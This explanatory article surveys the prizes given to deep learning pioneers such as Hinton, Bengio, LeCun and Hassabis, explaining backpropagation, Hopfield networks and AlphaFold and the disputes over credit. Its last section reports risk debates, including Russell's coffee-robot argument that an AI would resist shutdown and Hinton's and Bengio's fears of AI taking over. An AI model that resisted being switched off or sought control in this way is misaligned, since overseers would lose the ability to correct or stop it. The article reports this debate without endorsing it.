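# The BBVA Foundation awards and the other scientific prizes given to deep learning pioneers

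## What is deep learning, and what did the Turing, Princess of Asturias and Nobel prizes reward?

Deep learning is machine learning with artificial neural networks that have many layers. An artificial neural network is a program made of simple connected units that learns by changing the strengths of the connections. Chatbots, machine translation and image recognition rely on deep learning. Between 2017 and 2024, four institutions honoured the people who developed it: the BBVA Foundation and the Princess of Asturias Foundation in Spain, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) in New York, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, which awards the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry. Geoffrey Hinton, a British-Canadian computer scientist, received a prize from all four. Some laureates have also become known for warning about the technology, and others dispute the warnings.

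### How a network learns

In ordinary programming, a person writes out the steps the computer follows. This works badly for a task like finding a cat in a photograph, because nobody knows how to state the steps in terms of pixels. In machine learning, the programmer instead supplies examples and a rule for adjusting the program. ACM (2019), announcing its award to three deep learning researchers, described the difficulty as finding learning rules that set the connection strengths to capture the patterns in the data.

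Each unit in a network takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each number by the strength of the connection it came through, and adds up the results. It then usually passes the sum through a simple curve before sending it on. (Without the curve, extra layers would add nothing, since a chain of multiplications amounts to a single multiplication.)

The simplest case has one connection and no curve. Suppose the connection has a strength of 0.5, the input is 2 and the correct output is 3. The network outputs 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is 2 too low. A common measure of the error is half the square of this gap, here ½ × 2² = 2. The program then calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the error changes as the strength changes. From calculus, the gradient is the output minus the correct output, times the input, or (1 − 3) × 2 = −4. It is negative, so a higher strength would lower the error.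 The program multiplies the gradient by a small number called the step size and subtracts the result from the strength. With a step size of 0.1, the new strength is 0.5 − 0.1 × (−4) = 0.9, the output rises to 1.8, and the error falls to 0.72.

A second step raises the strength to 1.14 and lowers the error to about 0.26. Further steps bring the strength closer to 1.5, where the output is exactly right. The step size has to be small enough. If it were 0.5, the first step would raise the strength to 2.5 and the output to 5, and the next would return the strength to 0.5.

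Backpropagation is the method that works out how much each connection contributed to an error, so that the program can adjust each one. If a second connection, of strength 1, follows the first, the output is still 1, which is still 2 too low. The second connection's gradient is the output minus the target (−2) times the number arriving at that connection (1), which gives −2. To find the first connection's gradient, the program works backward, multiplying the same −2 by the second connection's strength of 1 and then by the input of 2, which gives −4. The chain rule of calculus extends this to any number of layers, and one backward pass computes the gradients for every connection.

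Physics Today's *Nobel Prize highlights neural networks’ physics roots* (2024) describes two obstacles that kept the method from working well at first. Early networks had units that were either on or off, which have no usable gradient, so researchers had to switch to units with a continuous range of values. The second obstacle was that networks with about five layers or more took impractically long to train, because the gradient for a connection in an early layer is a product of many factors, and when these are small the product almost vanishes. Researchers overcame this only in the 2000s, with help from one of the models that the Nobel Prize later honoured.

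Nobody writes the rules that a trained network follows, and researchers still understand poorly how billions of multiplications produce an essay or a protein structure. This is part of the background to the laureates' warnings about two dangers. The first is misuse, in which people do harm with AI, for example with autonomous weapons or cyberattacks. The second is loss of control, in which AI systems more capable than people act against human wishes and nobody can stop them.

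### The 2018 Turing Award

ACM, a professional society for computing, gives the Turing Award every year for technical contributions to the field. The award is named after the British mathematician Alan Turing, and people often call it the Nobel Prize of computing. A committee chooses the winners. ACM lists the computer scientist Alex Aiken as the committee's chair for 2018–2019, and its members then included the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and the roboticist Rodney Brooks.

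On 27 March 2019, ACM named Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Hinton, and Yann LeCun of New York University and Facebook joint winners of the 2018 Turing Award. ACM credited them with "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" that had turned deep neural networks into an essential part of computing. The prize was $1 million, four times its value before 2014, according to the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *ACM A.M. Turing Award*. Google funded the prize and employed Hinton as a vice president at the time, but ACM's committee chose the winners.

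ACM listed each man's achievements. For Hinton, it began with backpropagation, citing a 1986 paper he wrote with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams. They showed that a network trained this way could form its own internal representations of data, which opened up problems that had seemed out of reach. ACM also cited Hinton's 2012 work with two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, whose network almost halved the error rate in ImageNet, a prominent contest in recognising objects in pictures. LeCun had developed convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of connections to every part of an image, and in the late 1980s he was the first to train one on handwritten digits. Bengio's achievements included a 2000 paper that represented the meaning of words as long lists of numbers, an idea that greatly influenced later language software.

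The Turing Award partly recognised the three laureates' persistence. According to ACM, by the early 2000s they belonged to a small group still committed to neural networks, and colleagues initially met their efforts with scepticism. ACM also gave powerful graphics processors and very large datasets a good deal of credit for the eventual success, alongside the laureates' ideas.

### The 2022 Princess of Asturias Award

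The Princess of Asturias Foundation is a private non-profit institution that gives awards in eight categories, from sports to literature. Its award for technical and scientific research covers everything from astronomy to medicine, so deep learning had to compete with work from all of the sciences. The foundation appoints a new jury for each category every year, and its *General principles* forbid its trustees to interfere with the juries' judgement. Each jury meets over two days, keeps its deliberations secret and decides by majority.

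On 15 June 2022, in Oviedo, a jury of fourteen chaired by Pedro Miguel Echenique voted unanimously to give the Princess of Asturias Award jointly to Hinton, LeCun, Bengio and Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind. The jury credited the four with "contributions to the advancement of Artificial Intelligence and its full integration in society", according to its minutes in the Princess of Asturias Foundation's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Demis Hassabis* (2022).

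The Princess of Asturias Foundation's rules for 2026 set each award at €50,000, split equally between joint winners. SoundTrackFest (2020), a film-music site, gave the same figure in its report on an award to the composer John Williams, two years before the deep learning award. Each of the four deep learning winners would therefore have received a modest €12,500, along with a diploma, an insignia and a sculpture by Joan Miró.

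The Princess of Asturias jury rewarded something broader than ACM had. Its short statement lists uses of deep learning, including speech recognition, machine translation, medical diagnosis and the analysis of protein structure, but mentions no algorithm or paper. The jury described the present and future effect on social progress as extraordinary. Protein structure was the speciality of Hassabis's company, which helps to explain why he shared the prize with the three Turing Award winners.

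### The 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics

On 8 October 2024 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded the physics prize to John Hopfield, a physicist at Princeton University, and to Hinton for the "foundational discoveries and inventions" behind machine learning with neural networks. The academy's Nobel Committee for Physics, chaired that year by Ellen Moons, prepared the decision. Hopfield and Hinton shared the 11 million Swedish kronor, about $1.06 million, equally. Bengio and LeCun did not receive the prize. The academy's *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024) deals mainly with two models from the 1980s. ACM had also listed one of them, the Boltzmann machine, among Hinton's achievements, but the academy did not base its case on backpropagation, which ACM had listed first.

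Hopfield described the first of these, the Hopfield network, in 1982. It is a memory that can restore a whole pattern from a damaged part of it. Every unit connects to every other, and each is either on or off, like a pixel in a black-and-white picture. Hopfield gave each state of the network an energy, using the mathematics that physicists apply to magnetic materials, in which every atom acts as a tiny magnet and influences the others. In the simple version that Hinton (2024) explained to his Nobel audience in *Boltzmann Machines*, the energy is minus the sum of the connection strengths between all pairs of units that are both on. Three active units with connection strengths of 3, 3 and −1 therefore have an energy of −5.

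The network stores a picture when its connections are set so that the picture has low energy. To recall the picture, it starts from a smudged version and goes through its units one at a time, switching any unit whose change would lower the energy. Hopfield compared this to a ball rolling into the nearest valley of a hilly landscape. The same network can store several pictures, each in its own valley. His first network had 30 units and 435 connections, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024) points out, whereas a large language model today can have more than a trillion adjustable numbers.

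Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski, a former student of Hopfield's, developed the Boltzmann machine and published it with David Ackley in 1985. It adds hidden units and chance to the Hopfield network. The hidden units hold no part of the picture and can represent regularities in it. Chance makes a unit sometimes switch in the direction that raises the energy, so the network can climb out of a poor valley. After the network has run for long enough, the probability that it is in a given state depends only on that state's energy, and states with lower energy are more likely. This probability follows an equation of the nineteenth-century physicist Ludwig Boltzmann.

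Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the program fixes a real example on the visible units and slightly strengthens the connection between any two units that are on together. In the second, it lets the network run freely and slightly weakens the connection between any two units that are on together. The patterns the network produces by itself gradually come to resemble the examples, which makes the network an early generative model.

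It was also too slow to be of much use. In the 2000s Hinton and colleagues sped it up by removing the connections between hidden units. They stacked several of these restricted machines to give a deep network sensible starting connection strengths, then trained the network with backpropagation. Within a few years researchers had found other ways to start training and stopped using the Boltzmann machine.

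### Is the work physics?

Nobel Prize Outreach's *Discoveries behind AI* (2024) quotes Alfred Nobel's will, which reserves the physics prize for the most important discovery or invention "within the field of physics". The academy gave two reasons for thinking that neural networks qualify. First, the laureates used tools from physics, namely the theory of magnetic materials and statistical physics, which deals with systems of many similar parts. Second, physicists now use neural networks themselves, for instance to sift the data in which they found the Higgs particle and to reduce noise in gravitational-wave measurements.

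The second reason is weaker, because physicists depend on many things that are not physics, including good software. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, acknowledged the networks' "profound effect on physics research" but asked whether they resulted from such research. She called the award "a bit of a stretch", in remarks reprinted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Who Developed the Building Blocks of Artificial Intelligence Win Nobel Prize* (2024). More bluntly, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder said the research belonged to computer science and regretted that physics had lost its one day a year in the public eye, according to Scientific American's *AI Comes to the Nobels*. Andrew Lensen, an AI lecturer in New Zealand, noted in Cosmos' *Did the physics Nobel committee get swept up in the AI hype?* that computing already has the Turing Award, which Hinton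 had won.

The argument from origins is stronger, at least for Hopfield. Wettlaufer and Hansson (2024), both former members of the physics committee, argued in *John Wettlaufer and Hans Hansson on the 2024 Nobel Prize* that Hopfield's achievement was to show that memory can arise through emergence, in which many simple parts together produce behaviour that nobody could predict from the rules for each part. Physicists had studied such effects in magnets for decades, and many of them took up neural networks in the 1980s because of Hopfield's paper. Hopfield titled his Nobel lecture *Physics is a point of view*, which implies that a discipline is defined more by its method than by its subject. By that definition, the Hopfield network counts as physics fairly easily. It is harder to include if physics is limited to the natural world, because the network is a human invention and only loosely resembles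 a brain.

Hinton's half of the prize is harder to justify as a physics award. The Boltzmann machine does come out of statistical physics, but today's AI systems learn by backpropagation, a word that appears in neither the academy's press release nor its popular account of the prize. Hinton admitted the problem in Metz's interview *The Godfather of AI* (2024), saying that backpropagation "has less to do with physics". He defended the Boltzmann machine by comparing it to an enzyme, which gets a reaction over a barrier but is not part of the final product, because nobody needed the machine once it had shown that deep networks could be trained at all.

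The strength of this argument depends on what would have happened without the Boltzmann machine. Graham Taylor, a former doctoral student of Hinton's, told Physics Today that it was arguable whether graphics processors would have brought about the same advance without it, though he thought the excitement around the machine had drawn in students and changed the course of events. That is a reasonable case for the machine's place in the history of AI but a less convincing one for a prize in physics, and Hinton did not really argue for the latter. He told Metz that a Nobel Prize for computer science, if there were one, would clearly have suited the work better.

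## What did the BBVA Foundation honour, and how do its choices compare with the other prizes?

The BBVA Foundation, the charitable arm of the Spanish bank BBVA, has a prize category for computing, so its jury did not have to decide whether neural networks count as physics. The foundation set up its Frontiers of Knowledge Awards in 2008. There are eight categories, each with a €400,000 prize that joint winners share. The current categories are basic sciences, biomedicine, computing, the environment, economics, the humanities, the social sciences, and music and opera. When Hinton won, the list included development cooperation and had no humanities category.

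Institutions around the world nominate candidates. People may not nominate themselves or stand in more than one category, according to the University of St. Gallen's *BBVA Foundation Frontiers of Knowledge Awards*, a guide for researchers seeking funding. The Spanish National Research Council (CSIC), the country's largest public research agency, appoints a technical committee for each category, which assesses the candidates and writes a shortlist, with reasons, for an international jury. CSIC also picks the chair of each jury. It therefore has considerable control over who can win, although the bank's foundation pays for the awards.

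### Hinton's award in 2017

The foundation announced on 17 January 2017 that Hinton alone had won the ninth edition of its award in information and communication technologies. It dates that edition to 2016, so the award appears under either year. Georg Gottlob, a computer scientist at Oxford, chaired the seven-member jury, and Ramón López de Mántaras, who directed CSIC's institute for AI research, was its secretary. The other members were Regina Barzilay of MIT, Liz Burd of the University of Newcastle in Australia, the Stanford roboticist Oussama Khatib, Rudolf Kruse of Magdeburg and Joos Vandewalle of Leuven (BBVA Foundation, 2017).

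The jury cited Hinton for "pioneering and highly influential work" on machine learning. Like the Princess of Asturias jury five years later, it mentioned no particular algorithm or paper. Its two main reasons were his approach, which took the brain as a model for machines that could perform complex tasks, and the effect of his work. López de Mántaras and Barzilay described a revolution that had astounded even AI researchers, who had not expected such rapid progress. The foundation's examples ranged from machine translation and voice assistants to software that predicts from a medical image whether a tumour will spread.

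The announcement also described Hinton's persistence, much as ACM later did. His thesis adviser urged him every week to change subject, and each time he asked for another six months. He could not raise money for neural networks in Britain and moved to the United States, then Canada. In 2009 he and his students built a speech recognition network that clearly beat existing software. Their 2012 image network had 650,000 units and learned from 1.2 million pictures.

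The foundation's headline went further than the jury, describing Hinton as the architect of the first machines able to learn in the same way as the human brain. The American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had already built a machine that learned with artificial neurons, the perceptron, in the late 1950s. There is also no good evidence that the brain uses backpropagation. Hinton himself wrote in a 2022 paper on an alternative method that backpropagation remained implausible as an account of how the cortex learns.

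The BBVA Foundation honoured Hinton two years before he won the Turing Award and more than seven years before he won the Nobel Prize, but well after his field had recognised his work. The foundation's biography of him listed honours going back to 2001, including Canada's top award for science and engineering, and Google had employed him since 2013.

### The protein structure award and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry

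The foundation's second award for deep learning was in biology and biomedicine. In January 2023, it gave the fifteenth edition of that award to David Baker of the University of Washington and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind for using AI to predict the three-dimensional structure of proteins.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can easily read the order of the amino acids from a gene, but measuring the shape can take months or years of work with X-rays and protein crystals. Since the 1960s biologists have known that the order usually fixes the shape, so a computer should in principle be able to work out the shape from the order. From 1994, research groups competed every two years in a contest called CASP to predict shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published.

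DeepMind entered its program AlphaFold2 in the 2020 contest. It first searches databases for related proteins in other species, because these contain a clue to the protein's shape. For example, the 10th amino acid in a chain might have a positive charge and the 50th a negative one, and the two might touch in the folded protein and hold it together. If a mutation makes the 10th negative, the protein may no longer hold together unless the 50th becomes positive. Over many species, the two positions will tend to change together. A program that detects this pattern can infer that they are probably close in space, although they are forty places apart on the chain.

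AlphaFold2 keeps two tables, one for the related sequences and one with an entry for every pair of amino acids in the chain, and repeatedly updates each from the other. The second table also has to be geometrically consistent. If amino acid A is 5 units from B and B is 6 from C, then A and C can be at most 11 units apart. DeepMind's researchers designed layers that pass information around such triangles, and the network learned to use them without the rule being written in. The last part of the network turns the tables into a position and an orientation for every amino acid, and the result goes through the whole network again for refinement. DeepMind trained AlphaFold2 by backpropagation on about 170,000 known structures. Its median score in the contest was 92.4 out of 100, and the organisers regarded a score of about 90 as comparable with a laboratory measurement.

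Baker's group had seen only an outline of this method when it built its own program, RoseTTAFold. Its network has three tracks, one each for the sequence, the distances between pairs and the coordinates in space, and they exchange information throughout. AlphaFold2 does most of its computation on the tables before it calculates any coordinates. RoseTTAFold was somewhat less accurate but needed much less computing power. The two groups published on the same day in July 2021, and a year later DeepMind released predicted structures for about 200 million proteins. Neither program shows how a chain folds into its final shape, and many proteins have stretches with no fixed shape to predict.

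On 9 October 2024, the day after Hinton's physics prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded the Nobel Prize in Chemistry to the same three people. Hassabis and Jumper shared half of the prize for structure prediction. Baker received the other half for protein design, the reverse problem of choosing a shape and looking for a chain that will fold into it. In 2003 his group had used this approach to make a protein with a shape unknown in nature. The BBVA jury had honoured Baker for prediction, although DeepMind's program was more accurate than his group's. The Nobel committee honoured him for design, which he had led for two decades, and that seems the better reason for giving him a prize.

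### The foundation's other choices in AI

Neither Bengio nor LeCun has won a Frontiers Award. The foundation has since honoured other branches of AI, some of which competed with deep learning. In the twelfth edition, the information technology award went to Isabelle Guyon, Bernhard Schölkopf and Vladimir Vapnik, who developed support vector machines and related methods. A support vector machine separates two groups of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap. If one group lies at 1 and 2 on a line and the other at 6 and 7, the boundary goes at 4, halfway between 2 and 6. In the 1990s and early 2000s, many researchers preferred these methods to neural networks, partly because the mathematics was cleaner.

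Judea Pearl won the fourteenth edition. He had shown how a computer can reason with probabilities using a network of arrows from causes to effects, and later how to tell cause from correlation. For example, a falling barometer predicts rain, but pushing the needle down will not make it rain. Pearl has dismissed deep learning's successes as curve fitting. BBVA reported that the seventeenth edition went to Anil Jain and Michael I. Jordan. Jain is best known for fingerprint and face recognition, and Jordan for connecting machine learning with statistics.

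The foundation often gave the award in this category to people who had already won ACM's Turing Award, though Hinton received the Frontiers Award first. Pearl had won the Turing Award in 2011, about a decade before his Frontiers Award, and Stephen Cook, the Frontiers winner just before Hinton, had won it in 1982.

### The prizes side by side

| Award and date | Winners | Work named | Sole or shared | Sum | Funder |
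|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontiers Award, 9th edition, 17 January 2017 | Hinton | Machine learning | Sole | €400,000 | BBVA Foundation |
| 2018 Turing Award, 27 March 2019 | Bengio, Hinton, LeCun | Breakthroughs behind deep neural networks | Shared by three | $1 million | Google |
| Princess of Asturias Award, 15 June 2022 | Hinton, LeCun, Bengio, Hassabis | Advancement of AI and its place in society | Shared by four | €50,000 | Princess of Asturias Foundation |
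| Frontiers Award, 15th edition, January 2023 | Baker, Hassabis, Jumper | Prediction of protein structure with AI | Shared by three | €400,000 | BBVA Foundation |
| Nobel Prize in Physics, 8 October 2024 | Hopfield, Hinton | Discoveries that enable machine learning with neural networks | Half each | 11 million kronor | Nobel Foundation |
| Nobel Prize in Chemistry, 9 October 2024 | Baker, Hassabis, Jumper | Protein design (Baker), structure prediction (Hassabis and Jumper) | Half to Baker, a quarter each to the others | 11 million kronor | Nobel Foundation |

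Hinton received more money from the Frontiers Award than from the Turing Award because he did not have to share the Frontiers Award. Its €400,000 was worth roughly $430,000 at the time, while his third of the Turing prize was about $333,000. His half of the Nobel Prize was worth about $530,000. The sums are a poor guide to how well known the prizes are, since few people outside Spain and the sciences have heard of the Frontiers Awards.

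The 2017 award is also the only one in the table with a single winner. The BBVA jury could have added Bengio and LeCun, since the rules allow joint awards and the foundation has often made them. ACM's choice of three people fits the history better, because LeCun's convolutional networks were the basis of the 2012 image network that the BBVA Foundation counted among Hinton's successes.

### Later Nobel Prizes

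The foundation counts its laureates who later won a Nobel Prize and presents the total as an outside measure of the awards' standing. The total was 27 on the day of Hinton's physics prize, according to the BBVA Foundation's *The Nobel Prize in Physics has gone to Geoffrey Hinton* (2024). By June 2026 it had reached 34, with fourteen in economics, seven each in physics and chemistry, and six in medicine, according to BBVA's *The Frontiers of Knowledge Awards Champion Science and Culture*. The chemistry laureates include Baker, Hassabis and Jumper.

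Two more followed in October 2026, bringing the total to at least 36. Karl Deisseroth shared the medicine prize for optogenetics, a way of controlling brain cells with light, according to the Nobel Assembly at Karolinska Institutet's *The Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine 2026* (2026). Michael Woodford, who had shared the Frontiers Award in economics the year before, won the economics prize with Robert E. Hall, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2026* (2026).

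These numbers show that the juries choose eminent people, but they are much weaker evidence of foresight. The foundation does not publish a base rate for comparison, which would be the share of comparable scientists who win a Nobel Prize without first winning a Frontiers Award. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the foundation had honoured 200 people and 36 of them (18%) had gone on to win a Nobel. If 36 of the 200 most cited researchers in the same fields had also won, the juries would have shown no special insight. Nobel laureates tend to win other prizes first, so many award-givers can draw up a similar list.

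In its 2017 announcement, the foundation said that five of its 79 earlier winners, or about 6%, had gone on to win a Nobel. That percentage understates how well the juries did in fields where a match was possible, because composers cannot win a Nobel for their music and computer scientists ordinarily have no Nobel to win. It also excludes later Nobels among the 79, such as Deisseroth's, and any they may still win.

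A count of people also hides cases where the juries only partly agreed. The BBVA Foundation (2016) had honoured Deisseroth for optogenetics with Edward Boyden and Gero Miesenböck, while the Nobel Assembly chose Deisseroth with Peter Hegemann and Georg Nagel. The two juries agreed on the discovery but on only one of three names, which still adds one to the count. In economics, Olivier Blanchard and Jordi Galí shared the Frontiers Award with Woodford but did not share his Nobel.

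A fair test would compare each year's Frontiers winners in the Nobel fields with a rival list from the same year, such as the predictions that the data company Clarivate makes from citations. Hinton would be an odd case because the BBVA jury judged him as a computer scientist, and hardly anyone in 2017 would have predicted that he would win a Nobel Prize in Physics.

### Did Hinton create backpropagation?

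The BBVA Foundation's profile of Hinton states that his algorithms rest on backpropagation, "created by Hinton". This is wrong, and Hinton has said so.

The Finnish mathematician Seppo Linnainmaa published the core of the method in his master's thesis in 1970. To find out how rounding errors build up in a long calculation, he worked backward from the result to the inputs, using the chain rule to find how much each intermediate step affected the result. A neural network is such a calculation, though Linnainmaa did not apply his method to one. Paul Werbos, an American, worked out a similar procedure for training models in his 1974 Harvard doctoral thesis and described its use for neural networks in the early 1980s. Several others found versions independently, including LeCun, who published his in 1985.

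In 1986, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams added a convincing demonstration of what the method could do. In one experiment, reported in *Nature*, they gave a network facts about two families, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "aunt", the network had to produce the right relative. They trained it on 100 of the 104 facts, and it then got the remaining four right. They gave the network no other information about the people, yet its hidden units had formed what ACM called internal representations, with some units representing a person's generation and others the branch of the family.

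Hinton agrees with this history. In an interview for Martin Ford's book *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), he said that many people had invented versions of backpropagation before Rumelhart, that press reports crediting him with it were completely wrong, and that he had received too much credit. He said his main contribution was showing that the method could learn representations. The jury's 2017 citation does not mention backpropagation, so the award does not depend on the mistake. ACM's wording was more careful than the foundation's, because it credited Hinton and his co-authors with showing what backpropagation made possible, not with inventing it.

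### Schmidhuber's objections

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist, is the most persistent critic of the prizes. In 1997 he and Sepp Hochreiter published long short-term memory, a type of network that can retain information over many steps and later became standard in speech recognition and translation. He has a stake in the argument, since he might reasonably have expected to share some of these awards.

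In a 2021 report, Schmidhuber named earlier work for each reason ACM gave for the Turing Award. Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa trained networks with several layers in Soviet Ukraine in 1965. Kunihiko Fukushima designed a convolutional network in Japan in 1979, and Alex Waibel trained a related one with backpropagation in 1987. Schmidhuber's own group won an image recognition contest with a deep convolutional network in 2011, a year before Hinton's students won theirs. He accused the three laureates of repeatedly failing to cite the people who came first.

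In 2020 Hinton answered a similar attack by Schmidhuber on a Japanese award Hinton had received. He wrote on Reddit that he had never claimed to have invented backpropagation, and he admitted that he and his co-authors had failed to cite earlier inventors in 1986 because they did not know the history. He also said a public debate with Schmidhuber was inadvisable because it would only encourage him. LeCun had been blunter in *The New York Times* in 2016, saying that Schmidhuber was obsessed with recognition and kept claiming credit he did not deserve.

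Much of the dispute is about what a prize should reward. If it should reward being first, Schmidhuber has a strong case on backpropagation, and Linnainmaa deserved far more recognition than he got. ACM's citation was for breakthroughs that made neural networks a critical part of computing, and by that standard influence matters a lot. Linnainmaa's thesis had little effect on AI for many years, while the 1986 papers brought large numbers of researchers into the field. But prizes for influence tend to go to people who already have a good deal of recognition, because famous scientists at well-known universities find it easier to be influential.

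In December 2024, Schmidhuber published a complaint about the physics prize under a title that accused the laureates of plagiarism. It concerns Hopfield at least as much as Hinton. In 1972, ten years before Hopfield, the Japanese mathematician Shun-ichi Amari had published a network that stored patterns and recalled them from damaged versions. Hopfield's paper added the energy function, which explains why the network always settles into a stable state, and this link to magnets attracted physicists. That is a real contribution, and the overlap does not show that Hopfield copied anything. But it does make Amari's absence harder to explain, since the academy named only two laureates when it could have named three, and Amari was alive, aged 88. The academy keeps its nomination records secret for fifty years, so outsiders cannot yet know whether the committee considered him.

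## What did the laureates say about AI risk at each prize, and what changed?

Until 2023, the laureates who spoke about AI's dangers mostly meant misuse. Hinton and Bengio then came to fear loss of control as well, but LeCun did not.

### January 2017: Hinton on killer drones

In the BBVA Foundation's (2017) announcement of his Frontiers Award, Hinton said "we are very far away" from the film scenario in which intelligent machines rebel against their makers. He was worried about squadrons of killer drones, which he called a present danger, and he asked for a Geneva Convention on autonomous weapons. In BBVA's *Geoff Hinton* (2017), he said it would be awful if someone like Hitler controlled large fleets of small drones. Unemployment troubled him less. He thought the real problem was a society that did not share the wealth from better technology evenly.

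Hinton told the BBVA Foundation that machines would probably get smarter than people in almost everything, "but it'll take a long time". When pressed for a date, he said it would take more than five years and that it was safer not to make predictions beyond that point.

He was less cautious about cars, betting that within five to ten years a family buying a car would buy an autonomous one. Almost ten years later, most new cars still need a driver. He later said he had also misjudged general intelligence, placing it much too far in the future, so his timelines deserve little trust.

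Hinton was calm in 2017 almost entirely because he thought AI more intelligent than people was decades away. Two years earlier, Raffi Khatchadourian of *The New Yorker* had asked him whether people could control such an AI. Hinton said this was like asking whether a child can control its parents. He said a baby can control its mother because biology has wired her to respond, but he knew of few other cases in which the less intelligent party was in charge. He did not expect such an AI before 2070.

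### 2019: Bengio, LeCun and the Terminator

Bengio had similar worries about misuse when he won the Turing Award. He had already described some of them to the journal *Nature* in January 2019, two months before ACM announced the award, in an interview published in early April. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that he feared autonomous weapons and surveillance by authoritarian governments, and thought the most worrying work was going on out of sight in military laboratories, security organisations and companies that serve the police. He wanted governments to set rules because "self-regulation is not going to work".

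Bengio was hardly concerned about loss of control. In a New York Times profile that Gulf News reprinted, he supported a treaty against killer robots but dismissed the "Terminator scenario", in which a machine turns on its creator, as "ridiculous". He said that machines have no egos and do not long to be free, and that people who imagine a revolt are projecting their own psychology onto them.

LeCun gave a fuller version of this argument in September 2019, in a *Scientific American* article written with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argued that intelligence is separate from the wish to dominate. Humans have drives for survival and status because these helped their ancestors reproduce. AI did not evolve this way, so it has no such drives unless someone builds them in.

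The usual reply is that a machine can resist people without having any such drives. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. The robot cannot fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though it has no pride or fear of death. The same reasoning applies to almost any goal. In an online debate with Russell that autumn, LeCun answered that engineers would have to be very stupid to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards.

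That answer works if engineers can build reliable safeguards into a machine. It is less convincing for deep learning, because nobody can inspect a trained network and tell what goal, if any, it has acquired.

### 2022: the last prize before ChatGPT

Hinton and Bengio had not yet changed their minds about AI risk when they won the Princess of Asturias Award in June 2022. The ceremony took place in Oviedo on 28 October, about a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In an open letter to AI researchers, Bengio (2026) recalled that before ChatGPT appeared, he had played down colleagues' arguments that they were building something unsafe, and had told himself that any catastrophe was remote and that other people would find a fix in time.

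LeCun was already working on his own fix. Twelve days after the Asturias jury's decision, he published a paper describing a machine that would plan its actions. The machine would use a world model, a component that predicts the results of possible actions, and choose the actions whose predicted results scored best. Designers would set part of the scoring in advance, and the machine could not change that part by learning.

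For example, a kitchen robot might have a very high penalty for swinging its arm while holding a knife near a person. It would predict the penalty and choose another movement. LeCun has since presented this kind of design as his main answer to fears about control. Its safety depends on the designers anticipating the important harms and on the world model predicting them correctly. Both are fairly easy in a kitchen and much harder for a machine that runs a company or writes software.

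Hassabis was more worried than LeCun. In January 2023, the month of his Frontiers Award for protein structure, *Time* published an interview in which he urged the industry not to "move fast and break things". He compared some AI developers to experimenters who do not realise they are holding dangerous material.

### 2023: why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Hinton's departure from Google became public on 1 May 2023. He said he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, and that the company had acted very responsibly. He told *The New York Times* that he had once expected AI to become smarter than people in 30 to 50 years or more, but no longer thought so. Two days later he estimated 5 to 20 years, without much confidence.

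His main reason came from comparing digital computers with brains. He had been looking for ways to run neural networks on hardware that uses far less electricity, as the brain does, and concluded that digital computers have an advantage that makes up for the electricity they use. Many computers can run exact copies of the same network, each copy can learn from different data, and all the copies can then share what they have learned.

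Suppose two copies of the single-connection network described earlier both start with a strength of 0.5. The first gets an input of 2 with a correct output of 3, and calculates a gradient of −4. The second gets an input of 1 with a correct output of 1.5, and calculates a gradient of (0.5 − 1.5) × 1 = −1. The copies average the two gradients to get −2.5. With a step size of 0.1, both raise their strength to 0.75, so each has learned from the other's example as well as its own. With thousands of copies, a network can learn from more data than any person could take in during a lifetime.

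People cannot share connection strengths this way because no two brains are wired the same, so one person's connection strengths would be useless in another's brain. They have to use words instead. Hinton has estimated that a sentence carries about a hundred bits of information, whereas copies of a large model can exchange trillions of bits at a time.

Hinton also told *MIT Technology Review* that the brain has about 100 trillion connections, while the largest language models then had at most about a trillion. Yet GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person, so he thought backpropagation might be a better learning method than whatever the brain uses. This does not quite follow, because GPT-4 was trained on vastly more text than anyone could read, and a worse learning method can still produce more knowledge if it is given far more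 text.

The argument about sharing is sound, but it shows only that digital systems can gain knowledge quickly. To argue that they might take over, Hinton also needed something like Russell's coffee argument. He said that an AI able to set its own intermediate goals would soon learn that having more control helps with nearly everything else. He had doubted since at least 2015 that people could control a machine smarter than themselves, so the big change in 2023 was how soon he expected one.

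Bengio changed his mind after ChatGPT appeared. In his open letter, he wrote that the field was much closer than he had assumed to capable systems that nobody knows how to control. He also accused himself of motivated reasoning, of believing what he needed to believe to continue work he loved. He mentioned his children and grandchildren as a reason for devoting himself to reducing the risks.

Bengio changed his position more than Hinton did, because he dropped an argument as well as a predicted date. In a May 2023 essay on how rogue AI might arise, he no longer relied on the point that machines have no egos. He described two dangers that don't require a machine to have feelings: a person could deliberately give a powerful system a destructive goal, or a system with a carelessly chosen goal could come to protect itself in order to reach it.

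### October and December 2024: the Nobel Prizes

Hinton spoke about loss of control within hours of winning the physics prize. In a telephone call recorded for Nobel Prize Outreach's *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he said everyone knows that the answer to climate change is to stop burning carbon, but he had no similar recipe for AI. He said the next few years would show whether there was a way to deal with the threat of AI "getting out of control and taking over". He wanted governments to make large companies spend much more on safety research, and named OpenAI as one that should not be able to treat it as a low priority.

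The interviewer asked Hinton about the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed on safety rules for experiments that combine DNA from different organisms. Hinton admired what they had done but expected AI to be harder to control, because it has many more practical uses than the biologists' techniques.

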